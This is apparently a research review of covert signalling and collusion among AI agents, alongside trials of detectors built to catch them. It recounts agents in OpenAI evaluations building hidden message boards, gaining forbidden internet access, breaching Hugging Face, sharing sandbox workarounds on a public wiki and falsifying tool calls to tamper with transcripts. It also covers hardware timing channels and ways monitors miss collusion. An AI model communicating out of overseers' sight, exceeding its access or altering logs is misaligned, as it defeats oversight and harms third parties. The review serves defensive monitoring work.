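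The agents also invented the same thing independently. On 9 July one created a directory as a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, and its reasoning shows that it thought it was starting a new convention. The first clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came roughly eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to make one like it. The agents' reasoning suggests that the first two mailboxes came from shared tendencies, although a list of directories and creation times would make it look as if one idea had spread from agent to agent.

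### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the boards:

| Date | What drew attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board and gaining forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to an evaluation that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
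| 4–5 July | The store crashed and set off an alert | Staff rebuilt it, which cleared the board |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the store's credentials | Staff stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 repositories used for messages |

All three alerts responded to side effects of the agents' work, such as scanning or overload. If the agents had exchanged the same messages without straining the store or attacking anything, the alerts might not have gone off. But staff had seen the first board twice before the crash. A better detector would not have been enough, because staff also had to recognise why the messages mattered and tell those who could stop the run.

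OpenAI already had programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, because they were meant to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

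OpenAI later found that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what it was looking for and had used the incident to improve its monitors for its retrospective reviews. To judge how useful the monitor would have been in July, we would also need its false-positive rate on ordinary runs. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that signals out of habit and never mentions it in its reasoning.

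Even a good alert helps only if somebody acts on it quickly. After the incident, OpenAI said it expected responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) describes a later case, in September, when a model contacted an outside chatbot without authorisation. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after confirming the alert. In July, the new board had attracted 53 agents in three hours.

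### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the main board. Almost nine-tenths of those entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.

To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with this board, so agents that communicated only elsewhere could be missing. The investigators knew of other channels, including other parts of the store and outside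 services, and thought these carried a small minority of the communication.

The 1.2 million entries came from an area of the store that held about 20 million. The agents began their messages with a common prefix, which made the messages easy to pick out. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million entries and found that they did not look like intentional communication. This is reasonable evidence that the agents had no second board in plain language there, but much weaker evidence against a hidden code, because a signal carried by the order or choice of ordinary downloads would not look like intentional communication either.

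The investigators also could not have reliably detected signals carried by timing. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. Their estimates were good enough to establish which agents had probably influenced which others over several hours, but testing whether one agent responded to another's short delays would need more precise records.

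Most transcripts were also missing small parts, and at least 96 contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different logs, but the disagreement matters for anyone who wants to use tool-call records as evidence.

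Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents on the message board. The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators found no deliberate deception by their AI analysts but were not confident that they would have detected it.

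OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided the data, defined the period under study and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The May messages and the events after 13 July were outside the investigation's scope, so the main source for those is OpenAI's own account.

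### A public wiki full of messages

The Hugging Face incident led another group of researchers to look for traces of agents on the open internet. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included old wikis, and the researchers' search led them to DSE wiki, a German-language programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

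collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which the group published on 4 September 2026, reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents. The agents had to answer timed questions by looking things up online, and their developer had apparently meant them to read the web without writing to it. They started posting on 24 May with lists of useful links, which could have been notes for their own use. From 16 June they addressed one another directly, asked for answers and pooled their results.

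The wiki's moderator noticed the early posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. When the moderator deleted more pages later that month, the agents responded by making backup copies. The copies suggest that the agents wanted the pages to stay available, since an agent is unlikely to replace an accidental by-product that somebody has removed. In another exchange, an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked. The outside researchers couldn't check this claim because they didn't have the second agent's transcript.

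The posts were easy to understand, but it was harder to establish who ran the agents. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use the service, so this is weak evidence by itself. The wiki received visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had discovered the board and probably intervened. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on the wiki.

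Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-chosen names, but agents could have used several names each or shared names. It is also unclear whether the tasks were part of training or testing. The researchers believe these agents were probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

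It is also unclear why so many agents chose such an obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. Alternatively, copies of the same model may have tended to find the same site when each searched separately for one it could write to. OpenAI could investigate by giving the same task to copies saved before and after the relevant training and comparing which sites they try first. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the saved models or the agents' reasoning.

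The discovery prompted a wider search. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his AI agent search for the unusual names and repeated phrases found on the German wiki. He and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were a few posts, many were not independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to a company. Fortune (2026) quotes Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original researchers, as saying that the new findings point to activity before and after the period covered in the first report.

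Searching for known phrases finds only agents that write like the ones already discovered. It also becomes less reliable once the phrases are public, because people or unrelated agents can copy them, and it can't find messages without words. Analysing timing may not find those messages either, since Murtuza's test of edit times missed even the plain-language coordination on the German wiki.

Other site owners had to discover similar activity for themselves. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) recounts a 5 October report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation said that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Edits and heavy traffic are evidence of agent activity, but not of communication between agents.

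### OpenAI's containment tests

In both OpenAI cases, the agents communicated in readable language. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a statement of 23 October 2026, also reports communication through shared hardware, in tests where the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. Agents in separate virtual machines exchanged synthetic secrets (data made up for the test), although they had no network connection to each other and no shared file to write in. One agent changed the state of hardware that both machines used, and the other recovered the message from how quickly the hardware responded. The channels, which were slow, are covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

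OpenAI had told the agents to look for weaknesses. According to Huxiu, OpenAI also gave them source code, system configurations and information about vulnerabilities, and the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) in total. Few agents doing ordinary work would have this much help, so the result shows what the models can do in favourable conditions. It doesn't show that they would try the same thing unasked. The agents on the message boards did communicate without instructions, but they used far simpler means.

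A company that runs such tests learns which boundaries need attention before an agent crosses them unprompted. OpenAI used the results to fix software, make its networks more secure and add monitoring checks.

Synthetic secrets also provide much clearer evidence than an incident does. Suppose the tester gives agent A a random 64-bit number that exists nowhere else, and agent B later reports it. The probability that B guessed it is about 1 in 18 billion billion, and shared training can't explain the match because the number is new. The match still doesn't prove that A sent the number, because B could have extracted it through a side channel without A's help. To distinguish the two, the tester could leave the number with A, tell A not to communicate, and see whether B can still recover it. In OpenAI's tests the agents had been cooperating, so both the match and their actions pointed to a deliberate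 message.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, 1,200 were on the July board. That share, a few per cent, is not the probability that an agent starts signalling covertly, because most of the 1,200 joined a board that already existed and so are not independent cases. The whole episode could instead count as one or two inventions, since a smaller board had appeared about five hours before the main one.

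Neither figure would apply to other kinds of work. Unsolved tasks dominated the board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when they had larger reasoning budgets. Agents might start such a board far less often if their tasks are solvable and their budgets are small, and more often if they can solve their tasks only by pooling information.

Which cases are known also depends on what people happened to notice. The agents at OpenAI drew attention by crashing a server and breaking into another company, and those on the German wiki left thousands of readable posts on a public page. An exchange of a few bits through response times would probably not attract attention in these ways. Suppose that people notice 90% of conspicuous cases but only 1% of quiet ones. If they have noticed nine conspicuous cases and one quiet one, the best estimate is that ten conspicuous and 100 quiet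 cases occurred. The real detection rates are unknown, so the number of quiet cases could be much larger than this or zero. A developer could narrow the range by examining a random sample of ordinary runs as closely as the runs that caused trouble.

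## Trials of detectors built for groups of AI agents

People can't closely examine thousands of ordinary runs, so a developer would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. Most detectors built for groups of agents look for collusion, where some agents work together towards an outcome the operator has not approved. Collusion only partly overlaps with covert signalling. Colluding agents may talk over a private channel that the monitor can't read, and agents may signal covertly without harming anyone. Still, the researchers in these trials knew which agents were colluding, so they could count a detector's mistakes.

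Which detectors a monitor can use depends on the data it can access. A company that runs its own models can record their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text. A company that rents models from a provider usually sees only messages, tool calls and their timestamps.

### Probes that read activations

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers. The Core tier has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. In each scenario, a committee of four agents discusses a decision and votes for one of two options. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two of the four instructed to push the worse option and given a private channel for planning.

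The Transfer tier has six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, with 36 collusion runs and 36 honest ones. In the Stego tier, agents play 20 games of blackjack with collusion and 20 without. Each colluding pair invents its own code beforehand. One partner counts cards and uses the code in ordinary table talk to tell the other when to bet more.

The detector uses a probe, a simple classifier that Rose and colleagues trained on activations from Core. It learns the direction $d$ that best separates colluders from honest agents. A new agent's score is $s_j=z_j\cdot d$, where $z_j$ is its activations on a standard scale, so a higher score means that the agent looks more like a colluder. The monitor then has to combine the readings from four agents into one verdict on the group, and the researchers compared five ways of doing so:

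| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry probe | A classifier's verdict on the scores' variance, range, split and average |
| Sorted concatenation | A classifier's verdict on all four sets of activations, in order of score |
| Activation alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to one another |

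Suppose the four scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2. The peak is 2.1 and the split is 2.0, so both are suspiciously high. If a heated topic pushed all four scores up to about 2, the peak would still be high but the split would fall to nearly zero. A weakness of the split is that it assumes exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues argue that no single method is likely to be best in every case, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in each of them.

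On Core, probes for all four open-weight models tested reached an AUROC of 1.00, even in fields left out of the training data. Performance was lower in the transfer test, where early results from one model gave an AUROC of 0.84 for the asymmetry probe and 0.54, close to chance, for activation alignment. The asymmetry probe had apparently learned both general signs of collusion and signs specific to committee meetings.

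AUROC also doesn't show how well a detector performs when false alarms have to be rare. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion runs in Transfer at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 1% figure is uncertain, because a single false alarm among the 36 honest runs would be a rate of nearly 3%. A detector that flagged none of the 36 could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 8%.

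The blackjack results were much better. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00, although the probes had been trained only on committees. Claude Sonnet 5 did badly when it read the table talk. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, co-author Carissa Cullen says that it flagged every game when told to look for suspicious behaviour. Given examples of the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 games with collusion. But the probes were tested on only 20 honest games, so zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

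A monitor can get more out of a weak detector by adding up evidence over many rounds. Rose and colleagues describe this as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake $W_0=1$ and multiplies it after each round by a number that measures the evidence for collusion. If the agents are innocent, this number must average at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Then

$$\Pr\left(W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{at any time}\right)\le\alpha.$$

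For a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100. If every round multiplied the stake by 1.5, the alarm would come after 12 rounds. The monitor can check after every round without raising the false-positive rate above 1%, whereas an ordinary significance test will eventually give a false alarm if repeated often enough. The method requires knowing how innocent agents score, because a poor baseline would make the stake grow when nobody is colluding. Rose and colleagues left large-scale testing to future work.

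### Whether probes read the instruction or the decision

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could have scored perfectly just by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested for this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. They produced the refusals by adding a note to the prompt saying that the agent had declined. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, most with Qwen3-14B.

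A probe built using the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had a private channel and used it honestly.

They then trained a second probe with refusers among the innocent examples. The new probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, but it could have been responding to the note. When the researchers removed the instructions, the note and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.61.

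A third probe was trained on agents that all had the same prompt, which let them decide whether to join the collusion. Some joined and some refused, so the probe could not rely on differences in their instructions to tell them apart.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, without instructions or private messages (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
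| Agents that chose to join against agents that chose not to (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false positives | 86% | 19% to 45%, depending on the innocent examples in training |

Removing text gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could by itself lower its score. But the third probe still scored 0.73 with the same text removed, so the removal did not destroy all the evidence. Activations seem to contain some information about an agent's decision, though too little for a reliable alarm. Training on more examples of agents that chose to join did not help.

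The second probe would still be useful when a monitor can't see an agent's instructions, for example if an attacker has hidden them in a web page the agent reads. It is less clear that it would have helped with the message boards at OpenAI, where nobody had told the agents to communicate. In the blackjack test, too, the probes may have responded to what the agents had read, because the colluding players had discussed a code in private and the honest ones had not. Mohsin and Rahman did not test blackjack. A direct check would be to give some players a code but have them not use it.

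They found two other ways a trial can make a detector look better than it is. If researchers score a discussion after the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990, but the same rule detects nothing before the vote. And a classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, the agent's speaking position and the size of the committee scored 0.883 at separating colluders from ordinary agents, but only 0.542 at separating them from refusers.

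Public messages often contained little evidence. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a reader that had a record of which option every agent had supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe therefore outperformed monitors that read text largely because it detected the effects of private instructions, and a better reader of the same discussion would not have closed the gap.

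### Collusion without instructions

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt had to mention it. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained in the same way on honest replies. The probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers separated the two groups of agents with an AUROC of 0.995. It still scored 0.970 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the goal in public or in private. The probe trained on free choices fell to 0.668 on those early messages, with a confidence interval that reached chance.

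These scores suggest that probes can detect a goal that appears in no prompt, but the alarm thresholds from the earlier tests did not work well here. At the threshold set for 1% false positives in those tests, the first probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents and 28% with the original model. The second probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of runs with the trained-in goal. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have reacted to some other trace of the colluders' replies in the training data.

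Collusion that nobody trained or requested is harder to study, partly because researchers can't be sure that it happened. Rose and colleagues recreated an environment from Shi and colleagues in which two agents approve or reject each other's work. A bug limits the length of messages, so neither agent can send enough for a proper check, but some approve the work anyway. They counted at least one colluding agent in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five NARCBench methods did no better than chance, and the best, sorted concatenation, scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, in which case a probe for collusion would have been correct not to flag them.

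Rose and colleagues' Claude Sonnet 5 judge found explicit collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. By contrast, Mohsin and Rahman found that agents discussed the collusion openly in the episodes released by Shi and colleagues, which is why a word-count classifier scored 0.89 on them while their own probe scored 0.50. The studies used different runs, and the judge read the agents' justifications and reflections, while the word-count classifier read the channel between them. A monitor that reads only one kind of text could easily miss what agents write elsewhere.

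*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested how much an agent's activations add to the information a monitor already has. The agent received 1,710 requests to collude from a bank, UBS, and went along with 286. A classifier that read the agent's activations just before its reply predicted whether it would go along with a request, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a prediction based on the date of the request, its framing and the agent's earlier choices. The gap was wider at the first request, 0.79 against 0.64. The agent's chat replies were almost useless for prediction, since they expressed agreement at 7% of the requests it went along with and 10% of those it did not.

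### What happens to the false-positive rate

Detectors often rank agents well in a new setting, but their false-positive rate changes. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on committee discussions and applied it to code reviews, where its AUROC was 0.994. The threshold that gave 1% false positives on committees gave 2.5% on code reviews, and a threshold set the same way on code reviews gave 4.0% on committees. An operator therefore has to reset the threshold for each new task, which requires honest runs but no examples of collusion.

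To set a threshold for a rate of 1% in this way, the operator needs at least 99 honest runs, and for 0.1% at least 999. These runs also have to resemble the ones the detector will later be used on. Mohsin and Rahman found that new wordings of private instructions raised honest agents' scores enough to push the rate above the promised level. They fixed this by setting the threshold on wordings that were not used to train the probe.

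When the researchers told agents about the monitor, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and false alarms nearly disappeared. Detection fell mostly because all agents scored lower, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. A developer that changes what its agents know about monitoring should therefore measure the monitor's false-positive rate again.

Mohsin and Rahman also tried to identify the colluders without knowing how many there were. Their statistic compares the average score of each possible group $C$ with the average of everyone else:

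$$S(C)=\frac{\bar s_{C}-\bar s_{\text{others}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/(n-|C|)}}$$

$|C|$ is the size of the suspected group and $n$ is the number of agents. For the scores 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2, the formula gives 1.3 for the top agent alone, 2.0 for the top two and 1.4 for the top three, so the monitor flags the top two. Before the vote, this method identified the right agents in essentially every case. But it used the second probe's scores, so it was mostly identifying the agents that had received the instructions.

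### Agents that exchange internal states

Some developers let agents pass internal states to each other directly, as in Zhang and Emu's experiment. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for such exchanges and tested it in a simulated auction where some bidders formed a cartel to keep bids low. The monitor's first layer checks whether the state that one agent sends looks unusual compared with innocent ones, and the second checks whether it changes the receiver's bid. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state with a few features, to look for features that are rare or absent in innocent exchanges.

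The second layer is a substitution test. The monitor compares the receiver's possible bids after the suspect message ($p$) with its bids in a matched run where the message is blocked or replaced by a neutral one ($q$):

$$S_2=\max\left(0,\ \bar a_q-\bar a_p\right)+5\,D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $\bar a_q$ and $\bar a_p$ are the average bids in the two cases. Suppose the receiver would bid 100 or 110 with equal probability without the message, but bids 100 with 90% probability after it. The average falls from 105 to 101, which adds 4 to the score, and the relative entropy term adds about 1.8. The second term matters because a message can change how the receiver bids without changing the average. The first term is in units of money, so quoting prices in cents instead of dollars would change the relative weight of the two terms.

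The monitor raises an alarm only if all three layers flag an exchange in turn. The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different models. Kaur and colleagues classed runs as collusion even when the cartel coordinated in public text, so these figures do not measure the detection of hidden messages alone. They did not report how many cases the monitor caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

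In larger auctions, with 25 to 100 bidders, only hidden messages counted as collusion, and the AUROC was between 0.917 and 1.000. Some of these tests were very small, and the smallest had only eight cases (two exchanges, each under four conditions). The substitution test scored 1.000 at every auction size, while the first and third layers scored between 0.50 and 0.67, so the substitution test provided most of the evidence.

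An operator that hosts both agents could run such a test, but it would have to repeat each suspect decision without the message. The monitor had the cartel's schedule, so it examined at most 20 exchanges in an auction with 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs. Real monitors would have to find the exchanges first. Kaur and colleagues also supplied the covert message, a fixed code designed to make low bids more likely, and told the receiver to work out its strategic meaning. Their results therefore don't show how well the monitor would detect a code that agents developed on their own.

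### Detectors that see only behaviour

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, look for collusion in the damage it does to a shared task. Their agents do jobs such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients, and a formula $F$ scores how good the joint result is. The auditor calculates regret, the drop in this score compared with normal operation:

$$\text{regret}=F(\text{normal result})-F(\text{result with the suspected group})$$

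If the normal result scores 100 and the result with two suspected agents scores 88, the regret is the difference, 12. The auditor chooses a threshold $\Delta$ and counts the group as collusive if the regret reaches it. The auditor can't tell from $\Delta$ alone how often innocent agents would reach it, as they could from a false-positive rate. If honest runs vary by ten points, a drop of 12 is weak evidence of collusion. The score may also drop because the two agents misunderstood the task.

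A language model therefore reads the agents' messages as well. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents sometimes planned to collude and then chose actions that did not fit the plan, which they call "collusion on paper". In another test, they gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and watched for changes in their messages and choices. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude. Such a test helps a developer choose a model or design a system, but it doesn't measure whether a monitor could find a channel that the researchers had not set up.

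Regret doesn't depend on how the agents communicate, so it could detect harm from signals in delays or processor load as well as in words. It would miss signalling that didn't harm the result, and it can't identify the carrier. It also requires a task whose results the auditor can score.

*Audit the Whisper*, by Tailor (2025), uses statistics from repeated runs instead. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as a sequential test that combines several tests on text from fixed groups of agents. Weak evidence can build up over the runs, but an operator would need the same agents to work together many times. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, the method relies on mutual information, covers a fixed family of codes and was tested in environments without tools. Those tests wouldn't show how well it handles agents that can write files, run code or use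 shared services.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* proposes a broader detector for companies that can't inspect each other's models. It would combine five kinds of evidence:

- mutual information between an agent's behaviour and the outcome across many runs
- a shuffling test that swaps agents' names to see whether the outcome depends on who did what
- differences between an agent's text and innocent text from the same kind of task
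- the variety and regularity of the gaps between messages, and the rate of actions
- the order of tool calls and the variety of their inputs

Suppose a statistic for how regularly two suppliers take turns winning auctions is 18. Randomly swapping their names many times gives an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the real value is four standard deviations above the average. This would be suspicious if the suppliers were otherwise interchangeable, but a supplier with lower costs should win more often even without collusion.

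A classifier would combine the five results into one score, and the operator would use honest runs to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. Training the classifier also requires labelled examples of collusion. The proposal is to test it on codes absent from those examples. This test is essential because the classifier may have learned to rely on the particular evidence that the known codes left.

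The detection rates in the paper's tables are placeholders that show what the finished study might look like, and the paper states that they are not measurements. The paper therefore proposes a design but provides no evidence that the combined detector works.

Its theoretical argument doesn't depend on those tables. If $\epsilon$ is the relative entropy between innocent and signalling behaviour over everything the monitor sees, then for a false-positive rate $\alpha$

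$$\text{share of signals detected}\le\alpha+\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

$\epsilon$ is about 0.020 for one response from the agent that answers fast 60% of the time instead of 50%, so a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate could detect at most 11% of signalling agents. After 340 independent responses, $\epsilon$ is nearly 7, and the formula no longer sets a useful limit on detection. The paper predicts a rate of communication below which detection is no better than chance, but any such rate must depend on how long the monitor watches.

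*Emergent Covert Signaling in Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) also proposes an experiment but reports no results. Agents would negotiate without being asked to deceive anyone, and their exchanges would be checked for four signs of covert signalling: messages that reveal more than expected about an agent's private information, messages that stop working when paraphrased, messages that an outside reader understands less well than the intended receiver does, and coordination that is closer than the agents' stated commitments would explain.

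No single sign would be conclusive. Two agents could develop a harmless shorthand that outsiders don't understand, and a paraphrase could damage a message by dropping an important detail. The plan therefore distinguishes steganography from forming conventions, deliberate vagueness and deceptive coordination. The plan's second and third signs resemble the substitution test and Anwar and colleagues' comparison with a trusted stand-in.

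### How the detectors compare

The scores below come from different tasks and definitions of collusion, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector or design | What the monitor needs | Carriers covered | Tests with AI agents | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | Activations | Signals in wording; collusion planned over a private channel | Yes, four open-weight models | 38% caught at 1% false positives on new tasks; AUROC 0.99–1.00 on blackjack with the best methods |
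| Mohsin and Rahman | Activations | Collusion planned over a private channel | Yes, three open-weight models | AUROC 0.97–0.99 on a new task, with 2.5% to 4.0% false positives instead of 1% |
| Kaur and colleagues | Exchanged internal states and matched control runs | Internal states and public text | Yes, four small models | AUROC 0.854 for pairs of different models; no codes that agents developed themselves |
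| Nakamura and colleagues | Actions, messages and a way to score the task | Any carrier, if the signalling harms the result | Yes, nineteen models | Needs a scoring formula for each new task |
| *Audit the Whisper* | Text from repeated runs | Signals in text | Tests without tools | Limited to a fixed family of codes |
| *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* | Messages, tool calls and times | Text, timing and tool use | None reported | Placeholder figures only |
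| *Emergent Covert Signaling* | Messages, private information and actions | Messages and coordinated behaviour | None reported | No results |

### The missing trials of timing and resource signals

None of the trials examined here measures how well a monitor detects signals that language-model agents send through timing or resource use. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* includes a detector that uses only timing and action rates, but its figures are placeholders. OpenAI's containment tests examined what agents can do, not how often a detector would catch them.

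Researchers have also neglected other slow or indirect forms of coordination. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions. Chu also describes collusion between agents as severely under-studied, so a signal that passes one bit a day between agents would fall into both gaps.

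Entropy tests used on network packet timing are a reasonable starting point, but they may work less well on agents, because an agent's delays also depend on how hard its task is, how long its answer is and which tools it calls.

Probes might avoid this problem, because a plan to signal could show in an agent's activations whatever carrier it intended to use. But Rose and colleagues tested their probes on agents in conversation, as did Mohsin and Rahman. An agent that signals by pausing may write nothing at that moment, and one that signals out of habit may have no plan for a probe to detect.

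A useful trial would run agents on shared machines under the same varying load, with a known timing signal in some runs and none in others. The researchers would keep some signalling schemes, and all data from some days, out of the training data. They would also include agents that know a scheme but don't use it, to check that the detector responds to the signalling and not to the instructions. Measuring a 0.1% false-positive rate would be expensive because it requires many runs without signalling, but timing logs take up far less space than activations, and a company could collect many of them during ordinary work.

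## What the evidence implies for monitoring many agents

A company that runs thousands of agents has to decide what to do when a detector flags a pair of them for covert signalling. Most of these flags will be false even if the detector is good, because pairs that aren't signalling vastly outnumber those that are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10,000 pairs of agents interact and 10 of them are signalling. A detector that catches 90% of signalling pairs at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 9 of the 10, along with about 100 of the 9,990 innocent pairs, so only 9 of its about 109 alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 19 alarms, and about half would still be false. The 90% detection rate is optimistic in both cases, given that the best NARCBench method caught only 38% of one model's collusion runs on new tasks at a 1% false-positive rate.

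The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Since $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's July message board form 719,400, and 20,000 agents would form almost 200 million. Checking all 719,400 pairs at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 719 false alarms. Reducing that to 10 would require a rate of about 1 in 72,000, and the operator would need at least 72,000 pairs that are not signalling covertly to set the threshold.

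False alarms also tend to cluster. If a backup slows 50 agents at once, it could make all 1,225 pairs among them look linked. An operator should therefore check what the flagged agents have in common before examining any single pair.

A statistical alert can start an inquiry but can't settle it. A first review by staff may not settle it either, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed. A searchable record of past alerts, including dismissed ones, would help staff connect new alerts to earlier ones.

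The operator doesn't have to finish the inquiry before pausing the agents. A mistaken pause wastes some work, so pausing needs less proof than concluding that two agents were signalling. But even quick checks take a lot of time when there are many alarms. At 30 minutes each, the limit OpenAI set for its most severe alerts, one person would need about 360 hours to check 719 false alarms. OpenAI is also working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. If statistical alarms alone could trigger a shutdown, most of the runs they stopped would probably involve no signalling.

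### From an alarm to a finding

Before any alarm, the operator needs a map of the resources that agents share, which Kemmerer's matrix can provide. A good map also reduces the number of agent pairs to compare. If 1,200 agents work in 120 groups of ten, and no group shares anything with another, only 5,400 pairs need checking, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about five false alarms.

That saving disappears if the map is wrong. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but the package store connected them. An operator should therefore list its boundaries and also try to break through them, as OpenAI did in its containment tests.

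The operator also has to record when agents act and what resources they use, as well as their text. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing available. It retrieved exact times for only 20 tool calls, which the investigators used to check their own estimates. Recording times as actions happen is much easier, and at 100 bytes per action, a million actions take up 100 megabytes. These records should come from a system the agents can't alter, because at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts.

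After an alarm, the operator should preserve the evidence before repairing anything. OpenAI's July repair erased the first board. The company later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which was a reasonable precaution but ruled out replay tests. An operator could instead copy the shared storage before a repair and let a few investigators run the model in an isolated environment.

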